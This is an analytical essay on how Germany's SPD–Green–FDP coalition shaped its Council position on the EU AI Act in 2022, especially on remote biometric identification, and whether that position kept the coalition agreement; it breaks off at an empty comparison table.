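# Germany's position on the EU AI Act in the Council in 2022 and the divisions in its coalition

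## How the Council negotiated the AI Act and who spoke for Germany

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which ministers from the 27 member states sit, then had to agree on a common text. The Council settled its own version on 6 December 2022. Germany supported that version but attached a written statement asking for improvements. A coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) had by then governed Germany for about a year. Critics have since accused the coalition of breaking a promise in its coalition agreement, and of losing influence in Brussels because its parties could not agree.

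The Commission sorted AI systems by the risk their use creates. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, the Commission wanted to ban systems that clearly threaten people's safety, livelihoods or rights. Its examples were talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things and "social scoring", in which a government rates its citizens. A longer list of uses counted as high-risk, including scoring exams, assisting in surgery, weighing evidence in criminal cases and checking travel documents. Before companies could sell such a system, it had to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy and pass a conformity assessment. Apart from transparency duties in some cases, the Commission left nearly all other systems unregulated, including spam filters and video games. It also proposed special restrictions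 on police use of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Much of the later German argument was about these restrictions.

### The path of a text through the Council

A working party of national experts examines a proposal first, as the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out. For the AI Act this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The member state that chairs the Council for six months, known as the Presidency, runs the meetings and redrafts the proposal as a Presidency compromise text. Other delegations respond in the meetings and in line-by-line written comments, and the Presidency then writes another draft. The text then moves up to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which handles the sensitive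 and political points. Ministers consider the text last and have little left to negotiate if the ambassadors have reached agreement.

In December 2022 the ministers adopted a general approach, the Council's agreed version of a draft law. The Council of the EU's *Terminology to be used in Council and COREPER agendas for legislative items* (2012) defines it as a preliminary agreement, pending the Parliament's vote, that does not bind the Council later. In practice it matters more than this definition suggests. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) calls it a negotiating mandate, because it allows the Council to enter trilogues, the negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission on the final text. The Presidency leads those talks for the Council. A government that wants something outside the mandate therefore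 has to persuade the Presidency and the other governments to accept it, or hope that the Parliament asks for the same thing.

A text passes the Council if at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for it, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. It can fail on the population test only if at least four states vote against it. Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's people, so it could not have stopped the AI Act alone. It would have needed either at least three partners that, together with Germany, represented more than 35% of the population, or at least twelve partners of any size. An abstention counts as a vote against. This is awkward for coalitions because a government whose ministries cannot agree will often abstain, and so in effect vote no without having asked for anything.

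A government that can accept a text but dislikes parts of it can take the milder step of adding a statement to the minutes (in German, *Protokollerklärung*), which is attached to the Council's decision and leaves the text unchanged. Governments use these statements freely. In the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022) of the Coreper meetings of 16 to 18 November, Germany's statement on the AI Act follows several by Poland and Hungary, which explained, among other things, how they would read the word "gender" in a recommendation on long-term care. In the same record, Denmark supported a regulation on digital identity but regretted one of its requirements.

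The European Parliament has been wary of the practice. Its members reaffirmed in a report that such statements have no legal force and warned that they may muddle the interpretation of EU law, according to a summary on Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation. The committee chairs who prompted the report were worried about laws already adopted, whereas Germany's statement concerned a preliminary text, so any effect it had could only be political.

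### The negotiations of 2022

Council experts began work on the AI Act under the Portuguese Presidency in spring 2021, more than a year before the decisive months of the negotiations. Slovenia redrafted the first seven articles, which contain the definitions and the prohibitions, and France redrafted the rest. When the Czech Republic took the chair in July 2022, every part of the proposal had been revised at least once. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which went to ministers before their December meeting, is the source for this history and for most of the dates below.

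| Date in 2022 | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 June | France presents the first complete compromise text |
| 5 July | The Czech Presidency holds a debate on policy options in the working party |
| 15 July | The Czech Presidency presents the second compromise text |
| 20 July | It asks member states for written comments |
| 2 September | Deadline for those comments |
| 22 and 29 September | The working party discusses the third compromise text |
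| 19 October | The Presidency issues the fourth compromise text |
| 25 October and 8 November | The working party discusses the fourth text |
| 11 November | The Presidency sends out the final version |
| 18 November | Coreper agrees to it unanimously and without changes |
| 6 December | Ministers adopt the general approach |

The room for changes shrank as autumn went on. After the September meetings, the Presidency asked delegations to comment only on the points they felt most strongly about, according to the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), and combined these comments with what it had heard in bilateral talks. The October redraft still made a real change in scope, less than seven weeks before the ministers met. An earlier draft had dropped the words "remote" and "at a distance" from the definition of biometric identification, which raised doubts about whether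 ordinary fingerprint systems might fall under it. The Presidency restored the words there and throughout the text, and added that the identification happens without the person's active involvement.

Germany's decisive written comments, the ones its statement refers to, came later still. They are dated 8 November, the day of the last working-party discussion in the Council's account. The Presidency took in final written remarks from member states, but it sent out the finished text only three days later, on Friday 11 November, as Europe.Table's *AI Act* (2022) reported. Germany entered its statement at Coreper on 18 November, and the statement went to the ministers a week later as a separate paper, the Council of the EU's *Statement by Germany* (2022).

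### Why Germany began late

Germans elected a new parliament in September 2021, five months after the Commission published its proposal. The outgoing government took no position on the draft because of the election and left the matter to its successor. The federal government (Bundesregierung 2022) gave this explanation on 1 September 2022 in a written answer to the CDU/CSU, the largest opposition group in the Bundestag. By the time the new government took office on 8 December 2021, Slovenia had already redrafted the prohibitions.

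The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a working paper of 11 February, collects written comments on Articles 30 to 85 from 21 member states. Germany is not among them, nor are Greece, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Romania and France, which held the Presidency at the time. Germany's absence doesn't prove much about the delay by itself, because the table covers only one part of the law and five other states are missing too. But it fits the government's account that nobody in Berlin had settled the file before the change of power.

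The election explains Germany's lack of an agreed position better for 2021 than for 2022. On 1 September 2022, almost nine months into its term and a day before the Czech presidency's deadline, the government told the Bundestag that it was still agreeing its position. Some of this delay was normal, because the second compromise text was only seven weeks old and had superseded the French version the opposition was asking about. But the broad questions, such as how far to restrict facial recognition, had been under discussion since April 2021.

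The government did have its coalition agreement, which the three parties had presented in November 2021. When the CDU/CSU asked which key points the ministries had agreed on, the government answered by quoting the agreement. "We support the European AI Act," the parties had written (in German). They backed a tiered, risk-based approach and promised to protect digital civil rights, above all freedom from discrimination, and to define rules on liability. They wanted to avoid "innovation-hampering ex-ante regulation", meaning rules that a company must satisfy before it may act. Biometric recognition in public spaces and automated state scoring by AI were "to be excluded under European law".

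The parts of this passage are hard to reconcile. The AI Act's high-risk tier is ex-ante regulation, since a provider must pass an assessment before it may sell its product. The passage is consistent if "innovation-hampering" means that the parties objected only to prior rules that go too far. But its meaning then depends on which rules go too far, and a Green minister and an FDP minister could cite the same line against each other.

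The exclusions at the end are much blunter and have no exceptions. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, called them encouraging in *A paradigm shift in German digital policies* and hoped that "on the long road to Brussels these demands will not be softened". It wanted a total ban on biometric mass surveillance and found the agreement as a whole surprisingly vague.

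### Real-time and retrospective identification

The coalition parties wrote of "biometric recognition", but the negotiators in Brussels used the narrower term "remote biometric identification", which they split in two. The Council of the EU's final text defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a stored collection. The definition excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, for instance at the door of an office.

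In real-time identification, the system captures live data, compares them and identifies the person at once or nearly so, as when cameras in a railway station check passing faces against a list of wanted people. In retrospective identification, which the drafts call "post", the system searches recordings after a significant delay, as when the police look for a match in footage from a security camera or a private phone. An authority cannot avoid the rules on real-time identification by waiting a few moments, because the drafters explicitly ruled that out.

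In slides for an expert group, the European Commission had defined "post" systems as all remote systems that are not real-time. The Council deleted that definition from its list but kept an explanation in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret the law. The European Commission's *Recital 17* shows that the explanation remains almost word for word in the final Act. The distinction has large consequences because the Council's text prohibits only real-time identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions.

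### Who spoke for Germany

According to the Bundesregierung's answer of September 2022, two ministries shared the lead responsibility (*Federführung*) for preparing the government's position on the AI Act. They were the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK), under the Green politician Robert Habeck, and the Federal Ministry of Justice (BMJ), under Marco Buschmann of the FDP. The chancellor set up this arrangement by decree on 8 December 2021, the government's first day, and it was to last until the end of the negotiations.

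A third ministry spoke for Germany when ministers met. The AI Act belonged to the Council's telecommunications formation, where the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport (BMDV) regularly represents Germany. Its minister was Volker Wissing, also of the FDP. BMDV took an active part in the coordination at home, but in the Council it presented the whole government's agreed position, which a Green and an FDP ministry had jointly prepared.

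The SPD, the largest party in the coalition, held none of these three ministries. It did hold the Federal Ministry of the Interior (BMI), under Nancy Faeser, which is responsible for the federal police and so had a stake in the rules on biometric identification. The government did not mention BMI when the CDU/CSU asked who was responsible, so BMI did not share the lead. Nor did it represent Germany in the Telecommunications Council. Its formal role was presumably a say in the coordination among ministries (*Ressortabstimmung*), which any ministry has when a draft affects its field.

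Under Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, ministers run their own departments, and the cabinet decides when they disagree. A lead ministry therefore cannot overrule another one. It circulates a draft, the others object or consent, and disputes that officials cannot settle go up to their political superiors. A ministry without the lead can delay Germany's position, though it cannot write it. On the AI Act, the two lead ministries, which belonged to different parties, also had to agree with each other.

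In the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU asked the government about the law's scope, the definition of AI, the high-risk list, the duties of providers and the planned European AI board. The government gave a single reply to fourteen of these questions, including one about Germany's position on biometrics in the Council. It said that the ministries were still coordinating and that it did not want to pre-empt them.

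## What the coalition's parties and ministries wanted from the AI Act

Papers by the governing parties show roughly what the ministries still had to agree on when the government put off answering the CDU/CSU's questions on 1 September 2022. The FDP wanted room for innovation, the SPD wanted to protect fundamental rights, consumers and workers, and the Interior Ministry (BMI) had to consider the needs of the security authorities. The fullest of these papers date from January 2023, a few weeks after ministers had adopted the general approach, so they are better evidence of what each party cared about than of what its ministers had pressed for in autumn 2022.

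### The parties and their ministries

The FDP's members of the Bundestag worried that German companies were falling behind. The FDP-Bundestagsfraktion's *Positionspapier der Freien Demokraten im Deutschen Bundestag* (2023) cites a survey by the industry association Bitkom in which only 5% of companies with fewer than 100 employees used AI. The members wanted a narrow definition of AI that excluded ordinary software, and they wanted the Commission to be able to downgrade high-risk systems that turned out not to endanger fundamental rights. They thought companies should usually assess their own high-risk systems, because outside testing would be slow and expensive for start-ups. They also wanted some flexibility in applying data protection law and the AI Act in regulatory sandboxes, where firms try out new systems under an authority's supervision.

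Besides its business demands, the group called for the AI Act to protect civil rights and urged the government to argue "even more clearly" (translated from German) against facial recognition in public spaces.

The position of BMDV, the FDP ministry that spoke for Germany in the Council, is harder to establish for 2022. In a motion that the Bundestag printed in July 2023, the CDU/CSU credited the minister, Volker Wissing, with warning publicly against a law built mainly on bans, but said the warnings began in January 2023 and called them very late. They don't show what his officials had asked for during coordination in 2022.

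The SPD's aims became more specific during 2022. In April, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's digital policy specialists paired innovation with fundamental rights in *KI-Verordnung* (2022) and wrote that Europe could lead in AI. By 26 September, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, for instance when they apply for a job, and wanted providers to explain an algorithm's decisions where necessary. It also wanted independent bodies to assess high-risk systems, a requirement the FDP hoped to spare start-ups.

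In *KI-Verordnung* (2023), an SPD-Bundestagsfraktion press release of 18 January, the group's two rapporteurs demanded that the EU keep a wide definition of AI, extend the high-risk area and resist any dilution of it. One of them, Armand Zorn, saw an "acute" need for improvement in the Council's position, which the SPD's own government had supported six weeks earlier. Their position had wider support in the group. According to a Bundestag committee report, the SPD later referred to a decision that the whole parliamentary group had taken in early January.

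The Greens' position is less well documented. The Green politician Tabea Rößner chaired the public hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), but chairing it doesn't indicate a position. BMWK, the Green co-lead ministry, sent the Bundestag the reply of 1 September on behalf of the whole government, so the reply doesn't reveal its own view or that of BMJ, the FDP co-lead. The remaining evidence for the Greens is the coalition agreement they signed and several environmental demands that Germany later made in Brussels.

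The BMI wanted to preserve the security authorities' freedom of action. In September, Germany told the Council that its "security authorities are concerned" about a rule requiring two people to verify each biometric match. Such remarks were rare, and this one presumably came from the BMI.

### September 2022: one government, several voices

Even where the government answered the opposition's questions on 1 September, it did not address the disagreement between the FDP and the SPD over how many systems the strict rules should cover. The CDU/CSU had asked where in the law European values conflicted with the goal of catching up with the United States and China. The government named no such place and replied, reasonably, that protecting fundamental rights creates trust, which helps AI to spread.

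On 19 September the Council's secretariat circulated Germany's comments on the second compromise text as working paper WK 12224/2022. This let other governments read much of what the German government had withheld from the opposition. For example, the CDU/CSU had asked whether AI that controls emissions belonged on the high-risk list, and Germany told the Council that it did, with narrower wording.

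Germany marked its comments as preliminary and left a fuller statement on biometric identification for later. The document also looks unfinished. It refers several times to a separate position paper on public authorities, but has the placeholder "TITLE" where the paper's name should be. Germany said it was still discussing the rule that training data should be free of errors, and asked what the Commission and other governments thought.

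Two ministries seem to have written different parts of some of Germany's comments. In one comment, Germany wanted the Act to give individuals rights of their own, because otherwise they could not take action against anyone using a harmful AI system on them. In the next paragraph, it added that law enforcement might require restrictions on these rights.

### The definition of AI

Germany's short change to the definition of an AI system can be traced from the draft to the text that ministers adopted. In July the Czech Presidency had defined an AI system as one "designed to operate with a certain level of autonomy". Under this definition, the system uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer from data and other inputs how to achieve objectives set by humans. It then produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

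Germany proposed replacing "a certain level of" autonomy with "elements of" autonomy to improve legal certainty. It argued that the original wording left unclear how much autonomy was required, and that providers would have had to wait for the EU's Court of Justice to decide. Under Germany's wording, the test would be only whether a system operated with some autonomy. Germany also suggested explaining the word "autonomy" in the recitals.

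After Germany proposed the wording, the Presidency adopted it in the December text. *KI-Verordnung der EU* (2023), a paper by the German trade union confederation (DGB), quotes the phrase as "Elementen der Autonomie". Other governments may also have asked for it, so its adoption does not prove that Germany's comment was decisive.

The stated reason for the change, certainty for providers, sounds like an FDP aim, but the effect could well suit the SPD, since a system with very little autonomy passes the new test more easily than the old one. The DGB nevertheless saw a narrowing. It feared that in the worst case the law would cover no AI systems, because all of them execute algorithms and a lawyer could call their autonomy an illusion. That seems far-fetched, as a court would be unlikely to read an AI law as covering no systems. The DGB also made the milder complaint that nobody had defined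 autonomy in a machine, which Germany had more or less said itself.

The list of techniques in the definition of AI mattered more for the law's reach. The Commission had originally included statistical methods, search and optimisation, whereas the July definition named only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Germany accepted this limit and also shortened the list of logic-based methods in a recital, apparently to drop expert systems. The FDP praised Germany for supporting the narrower definition, and Bitkom (2022) welcomed it on the day of the ministers' vote. The SPD wanted to keep the wider definition but lost this point within the government and later in the Council.

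### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes selecting job applicants. In July the Presidency proposed a filter in Article 6(3), under which a listed system would be high-risk only if its output took effect without a human validating it, or if the output was more than "purely accessory" to a human decision and could therefore lead to a significant risk.

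A program that ranks job applicants might not be covered by the rules if a recruiter glances at the ranking after reading every file, but it would be covered if she invites the top five. The software is the same in both cases, and its provider has to classify it before knowing who will buy it.

Germany asked the Presidency to delete the filter, arguing that a provider can anticipate typical uses but can hardly ensure that customers keep to them. The customer's duty to follow the instructions applied only to high-risk systems, so it would not bind the buyer of a system that the provider had classified as harmless. The draft also did not require a provider to document how it had reached that classification. Germany saw "numerous possibilities for circumvention" and gaps in protection.

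Elsewhere in the same document, Germany endorsed the idea it wanted to delete, welcoming a recital that made the human's role relevant to classification, especially for public security. For critical digital infrastructure, it proposed almost the same test as the Presidency: a system should be high-risk only if its results take effect without human validation or are the sole basis for a decision. It therefore wanted to exempt predictive maintenance, virtual assistants and certain industrial control devices. Germany did not argue that recruitment needs a stricter rule than factory equipment, though that position could be defended. The likelier explanation for the inconsistency is that different ministries wrote the passages and nobody reconciled them.

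The December text kept the filter in a changed form. According to the DGB, listed systems now counted as high-risk by default and were exempt only if their output was entirely immaterial to the decision and so unlikely to create a significant risk. The DGB compared this loophole to a barn door. It mainly argued, as Germany had in September, that providers cannot know the many contexts in which customers will use their systems. Bitkom, by contrast, found the classification still too vague and wanted the law to judge the risk of each concrete application instead of whole categories of use.

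Germany also opposed giving the Commission the power to remove entries from the high-risk list, but the Council again took the opposite position. On this point, Germany's September position contradicted the FDP parliamentary group's January demand. So on classification, the SPD's aim had prevailed within the German government for the time being, even though an FDP ministry shared the lead.

Germany also wanted to add uses to the list, including AI in wastewater treatment, public warning systems and flood protection. For emissions, it replaced the Presidency's general phrase with named industries, including energy, metals, chemicals and waste management. It argued that a technical error at a plant in these industries could release toxic substances, and asked that the whole law treat environmental harm as a risk in its own right. These demands best fit the Greens, who held both the environment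 ministry and BMWK.

### General-purpose AI

General-purpose AI can be used for many purposes and built into other systems, which raises the question of how much its original provider must do about uses it did not choose. The July draft applied a reduced set of high-risk requirements to such systems if they might be used in high-risk areas. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

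Germany welcomed having a definition but distrusted one that depended on the provider's intention. It asked when that intention would count and who would establish it. It also asked how many systems would still fall under the normal rules if every system with more than one purpose qualified. It warned that a provider could escape its duties with a one-line disclaimer in the terms and conditions. Germany raised this under Article 4b, which sets the requirements, and left the box beside Article 4c empty, although Article 4c permits the disclaimer.

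One of its examples was an employer who uses a general image-recognition system to analyse photographs of job applicants. The employer does not sell the system under its own name and so does not become a provider. Germany asked the Presidency who then makes sure that the system meets the high-risk requirements, but did not propose a rule.

That was true of most of its remarks on the subject, which show concern about gaps in protection but hardly a settled view of who should bear the obligations. The FDP had a clearer answer by January, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn attention to the subject. It wanted original providers to meet realistic standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to pass on the relevant information, while developers of open-source AI would answer only for their own part. Bitkom likewise emphasised cooperation between everyone involved in developing a system.

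### AI at work

Germany had a clear position on employment. It proposed a clause allowing member states to set more specific rules for AI at work, by law or through collective agreements. Germany wrote that the AI Act must not be a "regulatory ceiling", because general rules might not suit a relationship in which one side holds more power. It added that the more specific rules should not generally exclude the use of AI at work, which may have made the clause easier for the FDP to accept.

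Germany also wanted to ban AI used for comprehensive surveillance of employees without a specific reason, where the resulting pressure significantly inhibits their self-determination. The proposed ban was aimed at software that evaluates messages and search histories, estimates how likely someone is to resign, or flags who may be spreading negative sentiment. Germany wanted a ban because companies could still have sold these products if they were classed as high-risk.

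Both demands fit the worker-protection aims of the SPD, which held the labour ministry. The unions had proposed the same kind of opening clause, modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. According to the DGB, Germany repeated the demand in its written comments of 8 November, but the Council did not adopt it. The DGB therefore expected the coalition to make it a central issue in the trilogues. It also objected that the Council classed AI that allocates tasks as high-risk only where the allocation depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, whereas the Commission had covered task allocation in general.

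### Smaller demands

Many other requests in the September comments concerned particular groups or technical details. Germany did not attribute them to parties or ministries, so the last column is inferred from their content.

| Subject | What Germany asked for | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Freedom for member states to adopt their own rules protecting minors | Fundamental rights |
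| Discrimination | Checks of training data for all kinds of bias, including bias outside the draft's limits | Fundamental rights |
| Equality bodies | An explicit right for them to see the documentation of AI systems | Fundamental rights |
| Environmental footprint | A common EU scheme to describe, and later rate, how sustainable an AI system is | Environmental protection |
| Self-learning systems | Permission to optimise performance without a new assessment, if the provider planned the change and the purpose stays the same | Innovation |
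| Technical standards | Deletion of wording that made voluntary standards sound compulsory | Innovation |

### Data protection, credit scoring and sector rules

Germany wanted the Act to leave data protection law untouched, including the national provisions that supplement EU law. It asked for this to be stated in several recitals and in Article 2, so that nobody could read the Act as overriding those laws. It also feared that the duty to log a system's operation could lead to unlawful retention of personal data. Yet it supported the Commission's plan to let developers in regulatory sandboxes reuse personal data collected for other purposes, if their systems served the public interest. The parties' aims could coexist on this issue because the rules would be strict in general, with an exception for supervised experiments.

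Credit scoring was more contentious. The draft classed AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, because a score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a flat or an electricity contract. Germany left that reasoning unchanged, including the reference to housing, but proposed exempting banks, insurers, pension funds, investment firms and payment services from nearly all the duties that providers of high-risk AI would have. They would only have to register the system and affix the CE marking, the label that declares conformity with EU rules. Germany argued that these firms already followed the "highest standards" under financial law and that the EU should avoid regulating them twice.

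This would have been a real loss of protection for borrowers. Germany's own remarks on bank supervision also weaken its case. The draft folded a bank's conformity assessment into its regular supervisory review, and Germany objected that the relevant part of this review relies on a questionnaire that banks fill in themselves, which covers processes but not the technical details of how an AI system is developed. If so, existing supervision could hardly replace the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy. The proposal fits the FDP's wish to spare companies paperwork much better than the SPD's promise to protect consumers, and the FDP held the finance ministry.

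For medical devices, Germany proposed a more careful division between the AI Act and existing law. The AI Act would apply only where it was more specific than existing rules with the same objective, as on data governance, validation and systems that keep learning in use. Medical device law would continue to govern everything else. Bitkom shared the concern, and in December it named medical devices and finance as the two areas where the AI Act might contradict existing regulation.

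## Did Germany keep its promise on biometric identification?

Germany had settled the core of its position on biometric identification before it told the Bundestag. On 1 September 2022, the federal government left the opposition's question about biometrics unanswered. But in its comments to the Council that month, Germany wrote that EU law must rule out real-time remote identification in public spaces. It added that "retrograde" (retrospective) identification, for example to evaluate evidence, "must not be ruled out by European law".

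The coalition parties had promised to get European law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces, and had named no exceptions. Whether they broke that promise depends mostly on the sentence about retrospective identification.

### The position from September to January

In September Germany postponed detailed comments because "final discussions are still ongoing", and entered the same reservation next to the prohibition and the clause on identity checks. The detailed comments followed in October, according to Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023), a newsletter from a Brussels news site that had obtained them. Germany repeated these points in its written comments of 8 November and in an internal paper of 2 December, which the government shared with the Bundestag before the ministers met.

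Digitalcourage, a civil rights organisation from Bielefeld, first made the November comments public in January 2023. Basic Thinking's *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023) quoted the key sentence in German translation. That sentence matches the September one almost word for word, including the example of evaluating evidence, so the distinction between real-time and retrospective identification had not changed after two more months of talks.

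Germany firmly rejected real-time identification in principle but gave little detail. The July draft allowed the police to use it to search for victims of crime, prevent certain threats and find suspects. In September, Germany left the boxes beside these exceptions empty, though it wrote "Deletion" beside other clauses it disliked. The draft also exempted identity checks on people who refuse to identify themselves or cannot do so. For this exemption, Germany asked only for a reference to EU law alongside national law. The reservation may explain some of these omissions, since a detailed comment was still to come, but if Germany wanted no exceptions, it could have used the boxes to ask for their removal.

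### The four gaps in the Council's ban

On 8 November, the date on Germany's last written comments, 24 civil society organisations addressed an open letter to the government (AlgorithmWatch, *Biometrische Überwachung im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum*, 2022). They welcomed the coalition's promise and credited the government with working for a ban. They also named four gaps in the Council's draft, and all four remained in the text that ministers adopted four weeks later.

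The ban covered only real-time identification, so the police could still search recordings, as Germany wanted. The signatories apparently didn't know this, since they described a discrepancy between the coalition agreement and the Council's draft text and asked Germany to press the other governments harder.

The ban also applied only to law enforcement authorities and those acting for them. It would not have stopped a shopping centre or a public authority outside law enforcement from identifying passers-by, although data protection law would still have restricted them. Germany's sentence on real-time identification had no such limit and, on its face, would have covered these cases too.

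The Council had also extended the exceptions beyond the Commission's list. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that police and border, immigration and asylum authorities could use the systems to identify people against their will during identity checks. Prisons and border control areas did not count as public spaces. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, objected that the authorities are looking for thousands of victims and suspects at any given time, so the exceptions could justify permanent facial surveillance. His objection applies to almost any list of exceptions, because a camera has to scan everybody to find one wanted person.

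Finally, the AI Act would not apply where a member state invoked national security, and the organisations feared that governments would use this to justify mass surveillance. In September Germany had not commented on the recital explaining the exclusion.

### Lie detectors, predictive policing and judges

Germany went further than the Council on several other uses of AI by the police and the courts. In September it proposed banning systems that decide cases in place of human judges, systems that police use to assess how likely someone is to offend or reoffend, and public authorities' use of lie detectors and emotion recognition. It argued that classifying AI judges as high-risk would not be enough, because AI should never replace a judge. It gave no reasons for the other bans.

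The choice between a ban and the high-risk category matters because an authority may use a high-risk lie detector once the provider has met the requirements on documentation, data and accuracy. Those requirements help if the system is badly made, but not if the idea of reading honesty from a face is mistaken. The EU's border agency Frontex had already tested such technology, according to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, an article first published in German in the newspaper *nd*.

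According to the same article, Germany wanted EU law to rule out automated scoring of debtors and of claims to social housing. This would be consistent with the coalition's promise to exclude state scoring systems, but it is hard to reconcile with Germany's September request to exempt banks and insurers from most duties on credit scoring. Germany had also asked in September that the ban on social scoring allow security background checks and the EU's migration and border databases.

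Germany's most contentious request was to take public authorities' use of AI out of the Act and regulate it in a separate law. There is a reasonable case for this, because the Act works largely like product safety law, while the police are already governed by detailed statutes and overseen by courts, and sometimes have to keep their methods secret. In September Germany had argued that public authorities might need different risk management, which could mean "aggravation or simplification" of a measure. Other governments also wanted a separate act for law enforcement.

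The request was hard to reconcile with the proposed bans. Public authorities are the main users of lie detectors and crime prediction. If the AI Act no longer covered those authorities, Germany's bans would have applied to very little unless the separate law repeated them.

AlgorithmWatch suspected that the separate law would be weaker. In *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* (2022), it cited a report by the news service Tagesspiegel Background that Germany had called for looser requirements in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Soon afterwards, the Presidency's text of 19 October exempted these areas from some transparency rules. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Germany no longer intended its proposal to improve the protection of fundamental rights. The timing supports the suspicion but doesn't prove that Germany brought about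 the exemptions, since other governments had similar wishes.

### Closer to the Parliament?

Euractiv judged that the October comments put Germany "much closer to the European Parliament" on biometric recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing. Germany's proposed bans are good evidence for this. According to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*, which summarised Euractiv's analysis, the Council had classed assessing whether someone will commit a crime as high-risk, while the Parliament and Germany wanted to ban it.

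Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament who was negotiating the Act for her group, told campaigners in November 2022 that "only Germany" was against biometric surveillance in the Council, because of the coalition agreement (Patrick Breyer, *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*). Hahn had a party interest in presenting the government this way, but she was asking the campaigners to put pressure on the other member states, which would have made little sense if she thought Germany was the obstacle.

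The comparison is weaker for retrospective identification. At the same event Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it a loophole he wanted to close. Pingen reports in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that the Parliament adopted a ban on it in June 2023, with a single exception for prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation.

In Germany's own example, a murder investigation, police could have searched camera footage under either Germany's position or the Parliament's, though the Parliament would have required a judge's approval first. The Parliament would have banned other retrospective searches, whereas Germany did not want EU law to rule them out. Euractiv's reading is therefore correct for lie detectors and predictive policing, but only partly correct for facial recognition.

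### What the coalition had promised

Digitalcourage accused the government of breaking the coalition agreement, and the agreement's wording gives the accusation some force because it refers to biometric recognition in general. The parties could have limited their promise to real-time recognition, since the Commission's proposal had distinguished it from retrospective recognition seven months before they presented the agreement. The delay also makes little difference to the loss of anonymity. If the police film a demonstration on Saturday and run the film through facial recognition on Monday, they learn who took part just as they would have with live recognition.

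The government's best defence is that its promise covered only recognition "in public spaces". A detective who compares a suspect's photograph with a police database does so at a desk, and the photograph may come from inside a private flat. German police already used this method. The *nd* article describes a database at the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) with facial images of 3.6 million people, and cites investigations after New Year's Eve in Berlin as an example of such searches. If the promise covered every search of a recording, the coalition had committed itself, in half a sentence about AI, to having the EU ban an established method of its own police. It is hard to believe that all three parties meant that.

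In a second passage of the agreement, the parties rejected blanket video surveillance and "the use of biometric capture for surveillance purposes" (translated from German), and promised to guarantee anonymity in public spaces and on the internet. This wording makes the purpose of biometric identification more important than whether it happens in real time. It does not support Basic Thinking's reading of the passage as a ban without exceptions. Identifying a robber from footage of the robbery is an ordinary investigation, but searching a month of recordings from a railway station to see who comes and goes is surveillance, even though it isn't done in real time.

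The second passage therefore supports Germany's example but not its general rule. Evaluating evidence was only an example, so Germany was also asking the EU to leave the station search open. The government could reply that it remained free to forbid such searches in German law. That would be consistent with the second passage, which doesn't mention the EU, but not with the AI passage, where the promise was exclusion "under European law".

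Germany's written demands kept the promise on real-time identification but partly broke it on recordings. Germany could have proposed a ban with an exception for serious crimes, subject to a judge's approval, like the one the Parliament later adopted. That would have protected evidence work and stayed much closer to what the coalition parties had written.

### The Interior Ministry's part

Citing unnamed sources in government and parliament, AlgorithmWatch attributed both the weaker restrictions on remote identification and the exemptions for security authorities to BMI, under the Social Democrat Nancy Faeser. The claim is plausible, because BMI is responsible for the federal police and the September comments mention the security authorities' concerns. But the coalition was divided, so the sources may have had reasons to blame another party's ministry, and AlgorithmWatch published no document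 showing who had asked for what.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't clear the other ministries of responsibility. BMI was not a lead ministry, so it could not settle Germany's comments alone. The September comments, which the Green and FDP lead ministries were responsible for preparing, already included the sentence protecting retrospective identification. AlgorithmWatch seems to have recognised this, since it called above all on Marco Buschmann and Robert Habeck to remind Faeser of the coalition agreement.

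### The final AI Act

The EU's legislators kept the distinction Germany had wanted, but also kept exceptions for real-time identification. The police may use it for three purposes: searching for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing a specific and present terrorist threat, and finding people suspected of certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape or armed robbery (University of Luxembourg slides, 2024).

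Retrospective identification is legal but classed as high-risk. According to *Recital 95*, reproduced by DATUREX, authorities should use it only where strictly necessary, limit it to particular people, places and periods, and search a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. Under Article 26 of the Act, police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for a suspect or convicted person. They do not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect, which is often the purpose of searching evidence.

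Germany's proposed bans on other tools had mixed results. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, criticised the December 2023 deal for banning emotion recognition at work and in education but not in policing and border control, where it considered the technology most harmful.

| Use of AI | What Germany had asked for | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
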